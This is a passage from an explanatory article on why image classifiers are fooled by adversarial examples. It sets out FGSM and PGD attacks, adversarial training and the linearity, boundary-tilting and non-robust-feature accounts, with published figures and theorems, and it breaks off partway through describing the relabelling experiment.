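# Superposition, linearity and non-robust features as explanations of adversarial examples

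## What adversarial examples are and what an explanation must account for

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model with a small, carefully chosen change that makes the model's answer wrong but leaves the true answer the same. Most research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take the colour values of a picture and return one label from a fixed list. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and computed a faint pattern of pixel changes for each one. One photograph, reprinted in the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), shows a dog. With the pattern added, it still looks like the same dog to a person, but AlexNet labels it an ostrich.

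Gorton and Lewis (2025) write in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that no explanation of adversarial examples is widely accepted after nearly a decade of intensive work. One candidate explanation attributes them to the near-linearity of networks, another to patterns in the training data, and a third to the way networks pack what they have learned into a limited space.

### How large a change is

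To a network, a colour picture is a long list of numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. Write $x$ for the list and $\delta$ for the change an attacker adds to it. Two measures of the size of $\delta$ are in common use:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

The ℓ2 norm of a perturbation is its straight-line length. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, however many others change. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest size the attacker may use, measured in the chosen norm.

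A claim that a network is "robust" means little without a norm and a budget, because one budget can allow a change that another forbids. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels, which makes 3,072 numbers per image. A common ℓ∞ budget for it is 8/255, so every number may move by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary 8-bit image. Moving every number by that much changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of $(8/255)\times\sqrt{3072}$, or about 1.7, which exceeds a common ℓ2 budget of 0.5. But that ℓ2 budget would let an attacker shift one number by half its range, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. Neither norm is a good model of human sight. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used ℓ∞ and left better measures of visual similarity to future research.

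### How an attack finds the change

The direction of a change to an image matters far more than its size, so random noise is a very poor attack. Szegedy and colleagues tested this with two small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Adversarial changes with an average size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced each network's accuracy to zero, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors in either. Even noise of size 1, which made the digits hardly readable, left accuracy at 51%.

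Attackers keep the network's weights fixed and use the input gradient to find the direction in which to change a picture. Training relies on a loss, $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that measures how badly a network with weights $\theta$ does on input $x$ with true label $y$. The training algorithm uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights to adjust them. The same calculation also gives the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, which has one entry for every number in the picture. Each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that number increases.

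The simplest way to use the gradient is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

The attack raises each number by ε where the gradient is positive and lowers it by ε where the gradient is negative. If the loss were exactly linear in the input, no other change within the same ℓ∞ limit could increase the loss more. The attack needs only one gradient calculation. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the output of GoogLeNet, a large photograph classifier, with an ε of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. On MNIST, with a much larger ε of 0.25, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers.

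Real networks aren't exactly linear, and a single step can land in a poor spot. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that FGSM understates how vulnerable a network is in the worst case. Projected gradient descent (PGD) fixes much of this by taking many small steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The attacker usually starts from a random point within the budget, computes the gradient there and takes a step of size α. The projection, $\Pi$, then moves the result back inside the budget if necessary; for ℓ∞, it clips each number to within ε of its original value. The attacker then computes the gradient at the new point and repeats the process.

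Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD finds the worst change available by running it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers, which led them to conjecture that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. The clustering is good evidence for this, but they concede that gradient steps could miss an isolated, worse point. Although a successful PGD attack proves that a network is vulnerable, a failed one proves little about whether it is robust.

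An attacker can also aim for a particular wrong label, called the target class, by lowering the loss for that label. Szegedy and colleagues used a version of this attack, searching for the change with the smallest ℓ2 norm that would produce a chosen label. This is why AlexNet classified all the altered photographs in their published figure as ostriches.

### Training against attacks, and transfer

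The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, in which the network trains on attacked inputs that carry their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which PGD approximates. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the examples the attack produces. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained this way with FGSM as the attack, cutting the error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training instead with random noise that shifted every pixel by plus or minus ε left the error at 86.2%.

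Researchers score such networks by robust accuracy, the share of inputs a network still classifies correctly under attack at a stated budget. Clean accuracy is the score on unaltered inputs. Robust accuracy measured with any actual attack is an upper bound on the true value, since a better attack can only lower it. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% for their CIFAR-10 network against the strongest attacks they tried. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that re-tests published defences with a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack, lists their method at 44.04%.

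An attacker often doesn't need the gradient access assumed so far, because an attack made for one model can also work on another. This is called transfer, and Szegedy and colleagues found it between networks with different numbers of layers, and even between networks trained on disjoint halves of MNIST. Digits altered to fool the larger of their two small networks also fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time, but only 6.6% transferred in the other direction. In the experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, attacks made for the adversarially trained network produced a 40.9% error rate on the ordinary one, while attacks made for the ordinary network produced a 19.6% error rate on the adversarially trained one. An explanation of transfer must account for the failures and the differences between directions, as well as the successes.

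### How vulnerable classifiers still are

A network with no defence has no robustness by the usual test. RobustBench lists one with 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.00% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

Defended networks do much better but are still far from solving the problem. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reviewed all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes, and ImageNet is a large collection of full-size photographs in a thousand classes. These are his figures for the most robust model in each category.

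| Test set | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

*RobustBench*, the benchmark's own documentation by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, gives a different figure for the model in the first row, 73.10%, and ranks another model above it at 73.71%. By either count, an attacker making changes most people would barely notice defeats the best public CIFAR-10 model on about a quarter of test images. No public entry beats these numbers, but the newest one on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so somebody may well be able to beat them today.

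Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy on clean inputs. Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinarily trained one of the same or a similar design and found that the robust models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate, depending on the category. About half of those comparisons used a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With only exact matches the range is 4 to 14 points, so the inexact matches don't explain the drop. No robust model beat its ordinary counterpart by more than 0.4 points.

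### Two meanings of "feature"

All this describes attacks without explaining them. The explanations rely heavily on the word "feature", which different authors use for different things, and much of the dispute depends on the distinction between two of its senses.

A data feature is a function of the input, judged by how well it predicts the label. Suppose that photographs of dogs tend to contain more of a certain fine-grained texture than photographs of cats. The amount of that texture is a number that can be computed from the picture, and it helps tell the classes apart, so it is a data feature whether or not anyone has ever trained a network on those photographs.

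A feature direction belongs to a trained network. A layer with 512 units turns each picture into 512 numbers, its activations, and those numbers fix a point in a 512-dimensional space. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks often assume that particular directions in this space stand for particular properties. Gorton and Lewis write the activations $h$ of a layer as

$$h = \sum_i a_i \vec{f}_i + \vec{b}$$

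where $\vec{f}_i$ is the direction for property $i$, $a_i$ is the strength of that property in the current picture and $\vec{b}$ is a constant offset. One direction might stand for floppy ears, for example. A picture with floppy ears moves the activations along it, and later layers can recover that fact by measuring how far along the direction the activations lie.

A property can be a feature in one sense and not in the other. The dog texture could predict the label in a dataset even if a given network has no direction for it. A network could also have a direction for something that predicts no label, such as a watermark. So "the attack works by changing features" could be a claim about statistical patterns in the data or about the geometry of one network's activations, and evidence for the first claim isn't automatically evidence for the second.

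### The facts to be explained

Any account of adversarial examples should fit at least the following.

1. They exist in nearly all trained networks. Szegedy and colleagues found one for every image they tried, in every network they studied. Simple linear classifiers with no hidden layers have them too, so depth can't be the whole cause.

2. The changes are small, well below the level of random noise that the same network tolerates.

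3. The changes look like noise. Gorton and Lewis describe them as unstructured and high-frequency, with no visible trace of the objects involved, although they are anything but random.

4. They transfer, unevenly, to networks with other designs and other training data.

5. They can teach a new model the right classes. In the relabelling experiment, which Gorton and Lewis credit to Ilyas and colleagues (2019), a new network trains on attacked images that carry the attacker's target class as their label. To a person these labels are simply wrong, yet the network goes on to classify ordinary images correctly at a rate well above chance.

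6. Adversarial training reduces them, at a price. Besides the lost clean accuracy, Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary images.

Gorton and Lewis add that adversarially trained networks are easier to interpret, with more units that match concepts people recognise. This concerns the defence more than the attacks, but it follows more naturally from some explanations than from others.

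### The three accounts

According to the linearity account, a network's output responds almost linearly to its input, which has thousands of dimensions. An attacker can therefore make a tiny change in each dimension that pushes the output in the same direction, and these small effects add up to a large one.

In the non-robust-feature account, the data contain patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse, and networks trained for accuracy learn to rely on them. An attack alters those patterns, so the changed image contains real statistical evidence for the wrong class that a person can't see.

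The interference account starts from superposition, in which a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions. The feature directions can't all be at right angles, so each active feature adds a small false signal, called interference, to the readout of others. An attack slightly activates many features that overlap with the one it targets, and the false signals add up to a large error.

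## The linearity explanation

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that deep networks were vulnerable to adversarial examples because they were extremely non-linear. They suggested that misclassified images might lie in tiny pockets scattered densely among the ordinary ones, much as the rational numbers lie among the reals. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

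### The weight-sum argument

A linear classifier for two classes computes a score, $w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ holds one weight for each number in the picture and $b$ is a constant. Suppose it answers "dog" when the score is positive and "cat" when it is negative. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by $w \cdot \delta$. If no entry of $\delta$ may exceed ε, the attacker does best by moving every number by the full ε, in the direction given by the sign of its weight:

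$$w \cdot \delta = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon m n$$

Here $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average absolute weight. Every term has the same sign, so nothing cancels. Each extra input adds a term to the sum, but the largest change to any single input remains ε.

A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. If every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01 and ε is 8/255, the attack shifts the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. A dog picture with a score of 0.6 then falls to −0.36 and is classified as a cat. Random noise that moves each number up or down by the same ε mostly cancels out, and its typical effect is 0.017, about 55 times smaller. The argument therefore accounts for the contrast between attacks and noise. If the picture were twice as wide and twice as high, with weights of the same size, the attack would shift the score by about 3.9.

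Applying this arithmetic to a photograph classifier requires two further premises. First, as the input gains dimensions, the weights must not shrink, nor the ordinary scores grow, fast enough to offset the extra terms. Second, a deep network must behave almost linearly over the distance an attack covers.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave almost linearly because engineers design them that way. The most common unit, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. Engineers like ReLUs because networks built from nearly linear parts are easier to train. When they use S-shaped units instead, they try to keep the inputs in the middle of the curve, where it is almost straight.

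### The original experiments

FGSM is an attack based on this argument. The table gives the results Goodfellow and colleagues reported. Softmax regression is a linear classifier for several classes, and a maxout network is a deep network whose units each output the largest of several linear functions.

| Model | Test set | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
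| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s against 7s | 0.25 | 99% | not reported |
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, rescaled | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Radial basis function network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The logistic regression model had an error rate of only 1.6% on clean digits. An ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, which is clearly visible, but MNIST digits are almost pure black and white and people can still read them easily.

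The comparison with a radial basis function (RBF) network is meant to isolate the effect of linearity. The network's units respond to how close an input is to a stored centre, so its confidence falls as the input moves away in any direction, whereas a linear model's confidence keeps rising in one direction. The RBF network averaged 60.6% confidence on clean digits and 1.2% on the attacked digits that it got wrong. But it still got more than half of the attacked digits wrong, even though the attack was a single gradient step, which is weak against a strongly curved function. This is good evidence that linearity makes wrong answers confident, but weaker evidence that it causes the wrong answers. Attempts to build deeper versions failed because every model curved enough to resist attack fitted its training data badly.

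Two other tests fit the linear explanation. When the experimenters moved one digit steadily along the attack direction, the maxout network's class scores rose and fell in nearly straight lines. The wrong label held over a wide range of ε, so adversarial examples don't appear to be confined to small pockets. The experimenters also gave the models random noise. The maxout network assigned some digit a probability above one half for 98.35% of these inputs, softmax regression did so for 59.8%, and the RBF network never did. A linear score keeps growing as the input moves away from the training data, so one would expect confident predictions even on meaningless inputs.

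"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tested rival explanations. If vulnerability came from quirks of individual networks, averaging several networks should have removed it, but an ensemble of twelve maxout networks still misclassified 91.1% of digits when the attack was designed against the whole ensemble. A model trained to both represent and classify the digits did no better, misclassifying 97.5% of attacked digits.

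The success of FGSM shows that a linear approximation is good enough to find a direction that causes errors. The approximation may still become inaccurate farther along that direction, and it probably often does, because PGD causes more errors than FGSM.

### Whether dimension is enough

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, attacked the premise about size. An attack on a larger picture does shift the score further, but the score itself comes from a sum over the same inputs, so it may grow just as fast. The useful quantity is the ratio between them. For a linear classifier, the smallest ℓ∞ change that flips the answer is

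$$\varepsilon_{\min} = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\sum_i |w_i|}$$

and higher dimension makes attacks easier only if the bottom of this fraction grows faster than the top.

They checked this by training a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier whose boundary is chosen to leave a wide gap on either side, to separate 3s from 7s. They trained another after enlarging the digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which multiplies the dimension by about 51. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. To make the SVMs misclassify 99% of test digits, they needed an ℓ2 change of 4.6 for the small pictures and 31 for the large ones. Spread evenly, that is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the extra dimensions made the attack no less visible.

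They also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each picture is 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that is all black in one class and all white in the other. The SVM learned to ignore the left half and weight every pixel on the right about equally. If those weights are set to 1, an attack with an ε of 8/255 shifts the score by about 157, but the boundary is 2,500 away. To reach it, an attacker has to move all 5,000 pixels on the right by half their range, which turns that half visibly grey. If the attacker goes further, the right half takes on the other class's colour, and the picture becomes a real member of that class.

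This refutes the claim that linearity and high dimension are always sufficient, but it doesn't show that dimension is irrelevant, because the result depends on how well the weights line up with the pictures. In the CIFAR-10 example above, suppose that the signs of the weights are unrelated to the picture, whose values are around 0.5. The terms of $w \cdot x$ then mostly cancel, leaving a typical score of about 0.28, while an attack can change the score by 0.96. With four times as many inputs, the typical score only doubles, to 0.55, while the change from the attack grows to 3.9. Noise-like weights therefore become more vulnerable as pictures get larger, but smooth weights that follow the difference between the classes don't.

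### Boundary tilting

This leaves open why a trained classifier would have noise-like weights. Tanay and Griffin start from the fact that real images fill only a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel values. A classifier's boundary can divide the sheet correctly while tilting so far that it lies close to the sheet everywhere. The images are then well separated from each other, but each is close to the boundary in a direction along which images hardly ever vary.

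The angle $\delta_c$ measures how far the boundary leans from that of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns a picture to the class whose average picture is closer. The nearest-centroid classifier's weights point along the line between the two averages, and $\delta_c$ is the angle between those weights and the weights of the classifier under study. If the boundary passes midway between the averages, the distance from either average to the boundary is proportional to $\cos \delta_c$, so it shrinks towards zero as the angle nears 90 degrees.

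Tilting the boundary along a direction in which the data vary little can leave accuracy almost unchanged. In one calculation, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another, and tilting the boundary from 9 degrees to 81 degrees along the second direction changes the predicted label of only 0.2% of points. The distance to the boundary is proportional to the cosine of the tilt angle, so the same change reduces it from 99% of its untilted value to 16%.

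They suggest that overfitting causes the lean. When they replaced 5% of the pictures in the black-and-white problem with pure noise, the boundary of an SVM with regularisation (a penalty that discourages it from fitting every example) leaned by about 3 degrees. Without regularisation, the SVM separated the noise pictures perfectly and its boundary leaned by about 87 degrees. Although this second SVM was linear, attacks on it were barely visible and looked like high-frequency noise, as attacks on deep networks do. On MNIST, the lean grew from about 4 degrees to 83 as they weakened the regularisation, and the test error was lowest somewhere in between. After one standard way of rescaling the data, an SVM with 1.5% test error could be fooled by changes of about $10^{-18}$.

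All these experiments use linear classifiers, and the claim that the decision boundaries of deep networks tilt in the same way is a hypothesis. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) further conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt. I am wary of the overfitting part in particular, because networks that do very well on new images have no robustness at all. But boundary tilting is better read as a correction to the linearity account than as a replacement for it. The weight sum still measures how much damage an attack can do, and the tilt explains why that sum can be so large compared with the gap between the classes.

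### Gradients in deep networks

In a deep network, the input gradient takes the place of $w$. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) derived its expected size in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. To a first approximation, an ℓ∞ attack raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. With $d$ inputs, that sum stays constant only if the typical entry shrinks like $1/d$. But engineers give a unit with $d$ inputs starting weights of typical size $1/\sqrt{d}$, because smaller weights would make the signal fade from layer to layer. The gradient's entries are then also about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the sum is about $d \times 1/\sqrt{d} = \sqrt{d}$.

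This corrects the original argument, which held the average weight fixed and so predicted growth proportional to $d$. The team proved the $\sqrt{d}$ rule for untrained ReLU networks with fully connected layers or convolutional layers, which slide a small set of weights across the image. The number and arrangement of the layers make almost no difference. The proof assumes that each ReLU is off half the time regardless of the weights, and it doesn't cover residual networks, which have shortcuts around their layers.

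Training could have changed this, so they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained a network at each size. The gradient sums still grew with $\sqrt{d}$, and vulnerability rose with them, while clean accuracy stayed the same. Adversarial training with PGD weakened the dependence on $d$ and eventually removed it, though accuracy began to fall at about that point.

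That seems to contradict the result for enlarged MNIST digits, where size made no difference. Regularisation is the most likely explanation. The SVM's weights stayed smooth when the digits grew, and the deep networks' vulnerability also stopped depending on size once the training penalised large gradients enough. A higher input dimension can make a network more vulnerable, but how much more depends on how it is trained.

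Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that the average size of the gradient predicted vulnerability almost perfectly across networks trained in different ways, and that penalising the gradient directly gave nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and robustness as PGD training. This is the best evidence here that approximate linearity explains why trained networks fail. But the attacks were very small. The budget was 0.5% of the pixel range in these tests and 0.08% in the tests of image size, compared with about 3% for the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, and a linear approximation will fit better over a shorter distance.

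*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenges the linear approximation. A ReLU network is exactly linear as long as no unit switches on or off, so its input space divides into regions with a different linear function in each. The paper shows that FGSM's paths cross many of these regions, more than random paths do, and presents this as a refutation of the linear explanation. The result does refute the idea that an attack stays within one exactly linear region. But the gradient may change only slightly at a crossing, and the weight-sum argument still holds after any number of crossings if the gradient at the end points roughly the same way as at the start.

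### Networks that have learned nothing

A series of theorems shows that the gradient does behave this well in many networks with random weights. The reasoning is easiest to see for a single linear function with a random $w$. In high dimension, $w$ is almost at right angles to any given input, so the score is typically only about $\|w\|\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$. Dividing by the length of the gradient, $\|w\|$, gives an ℓ2 distance to the boundary of about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$. For a CIFAR-10 picture, that is roughly 1.8% of $\|x\|$. If the pixel values are around 0.5, the distance is also about 0.5, which happens to equal the common ℓ2 budget. However, the theorems for deep networks multiply this distance by constants that may be large.

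Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that the same distance, up to logarithmic factors, is enough for random ReLU networks of fixed depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. The output of such a network is small, and its gradient stays large near the input, even after some units switch off. Following the gradient downhill must therefore change the sign of the output within a short distance. The result holds for any distribution of inputs, so it doesn't depend on any special property of images.

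Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, showed that one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example in random two-layer networks. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended this to any fixed depth and a wide range of widths. Their proof is the closest to the original linear explanation. Some ReLUs switch on or off as the input moves, but in a wide network this barely changes the gradient, so the function is nearly linear over the distance to an adversarial example. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the restriction on width.

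The most recent results concern convolutional networks, the kind that most of the experiments on photographs use. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that a single gradient step of about the optimal length, $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, flips the answer of a random convolutional network with probability at least 95%. A simplified version of their proof needs three facts, each true with high probability:

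1. The output at the starting input is no larger than some constant $a$.
2. The gradient there has a length of at least $C$.
3. Within a distance of $2a/C$, the gradient changes by no more than $C/3$.

The gradient therefore has length at least $2C/3$ throughout that neighbourhood. Following it downhill for a distance $2a/C$ lowers the output by at least $4a/3$, which is more than $a$, so the sign flips. The theorem requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ordinary ReLUs, though the two researchers expect it to hold for them too.

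An earlier theorem reaches a similar conclusion without using linearity, so near-linearity is not the only explanation for adversarial examples in random networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) relies on the symmetry of a random first layer, which means that rotating the input has the same effect as drawing new random weights. If the rotated versions of an input split evenly between the two answers, then in high dimensions nearly all of them lie close to the boundary between those answers. For activation functions that are symmetric about zero, the later layers can have any weights that are independent of the first layer.

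None of these theorems applies directly to a working classifier. The proof by Bartlett and colleagues assumes networks far wider than any used in practice. Both convolutional results for standard architectures assume that the number of channels grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the image's size, but a colour photograph has only three channels. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that a random ReLU network whose depth grows fast enough with the input dimension computes an almost constant function, so an attacker can't change its classification.

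### What this means for learned features

Small, gradient-guided changes to the input flip an untrained network's answers, even though the network has not learned to rely on patterns that predict a label and training has not pushed it to store overlapping features. Neither non-robust features nor interference can therefore be necessary for this kind of sensitivity. Anyone who explains attacks by learned features has to show what those features add to the sensitivity that exists before training.

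Training may matter a great deal. A random network's answers aren't correct to begin with, so flipping one doesn't produce an adversarial example in the full sense, and training could in principle remove the initial sensitivity and create another kind. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. Two other studies suggest some continuity between untrained and trained networks. Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers to tell odd digits from even ones and found adversarial changes a few units long for most digits, on inputs scaled to a length of 28. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images, by an amount that again increased with $\sqrt{d}$. They suggest that networks return towards their untrained behaviour away from the training examples.

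The relabelling experiment is much harder to explain this way. The gradient of a random network carries no information about dogs or cats, so a new model could learn nothing about either class from perturbations made with it. Perturbations made with a trained network do let a new model learn to classify ordinary images, so they must contain information from the data.

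## The non-robust-feature explanation

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues presented the non-robust-feature account and the relabelling experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). On their view, an attack that makes a network label a dog "cat" adds patterns that are good evidence of a cat in ordinary photographs.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The definitions cover two classes, with the label $y$ equal to +1 or −1. "Feature" here means a data feature, written $f$ and scaled so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. It is useful if its value tends to agree with the label:

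$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho, \qquad \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every picture:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} \, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma, \qquad \gamma > 0$$

Here $\Delta$ is the set of allowed changes, such as every $\delta$ with an ℓ2 norm of at most ε, and "inf" is the lowest value the attacker can reach. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero but fails the second even when γ is zero. It predicts the right label on ordinary pictures but, on average, the wrong one under attack.

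Gabriel Goh worked out the linear case in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019). Suppose $f(x) = a \cdot x / s$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of $a \cdot x$ over the data and the average picture is zero. Then

$$\text{robust usefulness} = \mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] - \varepsilon \, \frac{\|a\|_*}{s}$$

For an ℓ2 attack, $\|a\|_*$ is the length of $a$. For an ℓ∞ attack it is $\sum_i |a_i|$, the same weight sum that measures the damage in the linearity account. In an example where $a$ has length 1, the ℓ2 budget is 0.5 and the feature's correlation with the label is 0.6, the attacker reduces the correlation only to 0.5 if pictures vary by 5 units along $a$. If they vary by 0.25 units, the correlation falls to −1.4. In this simple case, the non-robust features are those along which real pictures vary little. Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundaries also lean in directions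 of low variance, but they thought those directions carried no reliable information about the class.

Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that correlates with the label, whether or not the feature is robust. On this account, adversarial examples therefore result from the data and the norm. The data contain the predictive patterns, and the norm, which people choose to approximate their own sense of similarity, determines which of those patterns an attacker can reverse with a small perturbation.

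### The Gaussian model

Ilyas and colleagues proved a version of this claim for two Gaussian (bell-shaped) classes with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the data vary in each direction. The maximum-likelihood classifier is $\text{sign}(x^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu)$. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ divides each direction's contribution by its variance, so the classifier in effect measures distance in units of the data's spread. The attacker's budget is set in ordinary ℓ2 distance, and a step that is short in ℓ2 distance can be very long in the classifier's units.

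An example with two directions shows the effect. In one, the class means are at +1 and −1 and the variance is 1. In the other, the means are at +0.1 and −0.1 and the variance is 0.01. Both directions separate the classes equally well, because the means are one standard deviation from zero in each. The classifier weights them 1 and 10 and is right 92% of the time, but the average member of a class is only 0.2 from the boundary. A classifier that ignored the low-variance direction would be right 84% of the time, but the average member would be 1 from the boundary.

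The general result gives the extra loss that an attacker causes, when the attacker pays a price, set by a constant $C$, for the length of the change:

$$\sum_i \left[\left(\frac{C\sigma_i}{C\sigma_i - 1}\right)^2 - 1\right]$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the variance in direction $i$. If the total variance is fixed, the sum is smallest when every direction has the same variance, which means the data's geometry matches the ℓ2 norm. With $C = 4$, variances of 1 and 1 give an extra loss of about 1.6, while variances of 1.7 and 0.3 give about 35.

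Adversarial training in this model still learns the true means, but it replaces the covariance with

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $1/\lambda$ grows with the attacker's budget, at least while that budget is small. The classifier treats the low-variance directions as noisier than they are and relies on them less. Setting $1/\lambda$ to 0.1 in the two-direction example raises the variances from 1 and 0.01 to 1.19 and 0.137. The average member of a class is then 0.82 from the boundary, about four times as far as before, and clean accuracy drops from 92% to 86%. The angle between the classifier's weights and the line joining the class means also shrinks, from 79 degrees to 35, which fits the observation that gradients of robust networks look more meaningful to people.

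The loss of accuracy isn't inevitable. Ilyas and colleagues also give an example in which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, yet ordinary training produces one that is accurate but not robust.

### Training on rebuilt images

The Gaussian model assumes that non-robust features exist. To test whether real photographs contain them, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove them from CIFAR-10.

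The researchers started with an adversarially trained network, whose features should be mostly robust. For each training picture, they took another picture at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps until it produced nearly the same activations in the network's last hidden layer. They then gave it the first picture's label. The rebuilt picture should share the features of the first picture that the robust network uses, while everything else in it comes from the random picture and is unrelated to the label. They trained a new network on the rebuilt pictures without adversarial training and tested it on unaltered photographs. As a control, they also rebuilt the training set using an ordinary network in place of the robust one.

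| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on the original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, on pictures rebuilt with the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, on pictures rebuilt with the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

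Ordinary training on the right data can therefore produce some robustness, but at the larger budget the new network scored less than a third as high as the robust network. Part of the shortfall comes from the difference between rebuilt pictures and real ones. In a similar run at the smaller budget, robust accuracy was 77% on the rebuilt training pictures, 62% on unseen rebuilt pictures and 48% on ordinary test pictures.

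Li, Wang and colleagues repeated the test with AutoAttack in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023). They found about 19% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, close to the original figure, and about 12% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. They describe this robustness as limited, and the ℓ2 figure dropped to 8% when they trained without random flips and crops of the images. Rebuilding the data does produce some robustness, but it is a poor substitute for adversarial training.

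### The relabelling experiment

Removing features could have side effects, so Ilyas and colleagues also tested whether non-robust features are enough by themselves. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on correctly labelled pictures.
2. Choose a wrong target class for each training picture and use PGD to make the network give that answer, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10.
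3. Label the altered picture with its target class.
4. Train a new network on these pictures alone and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

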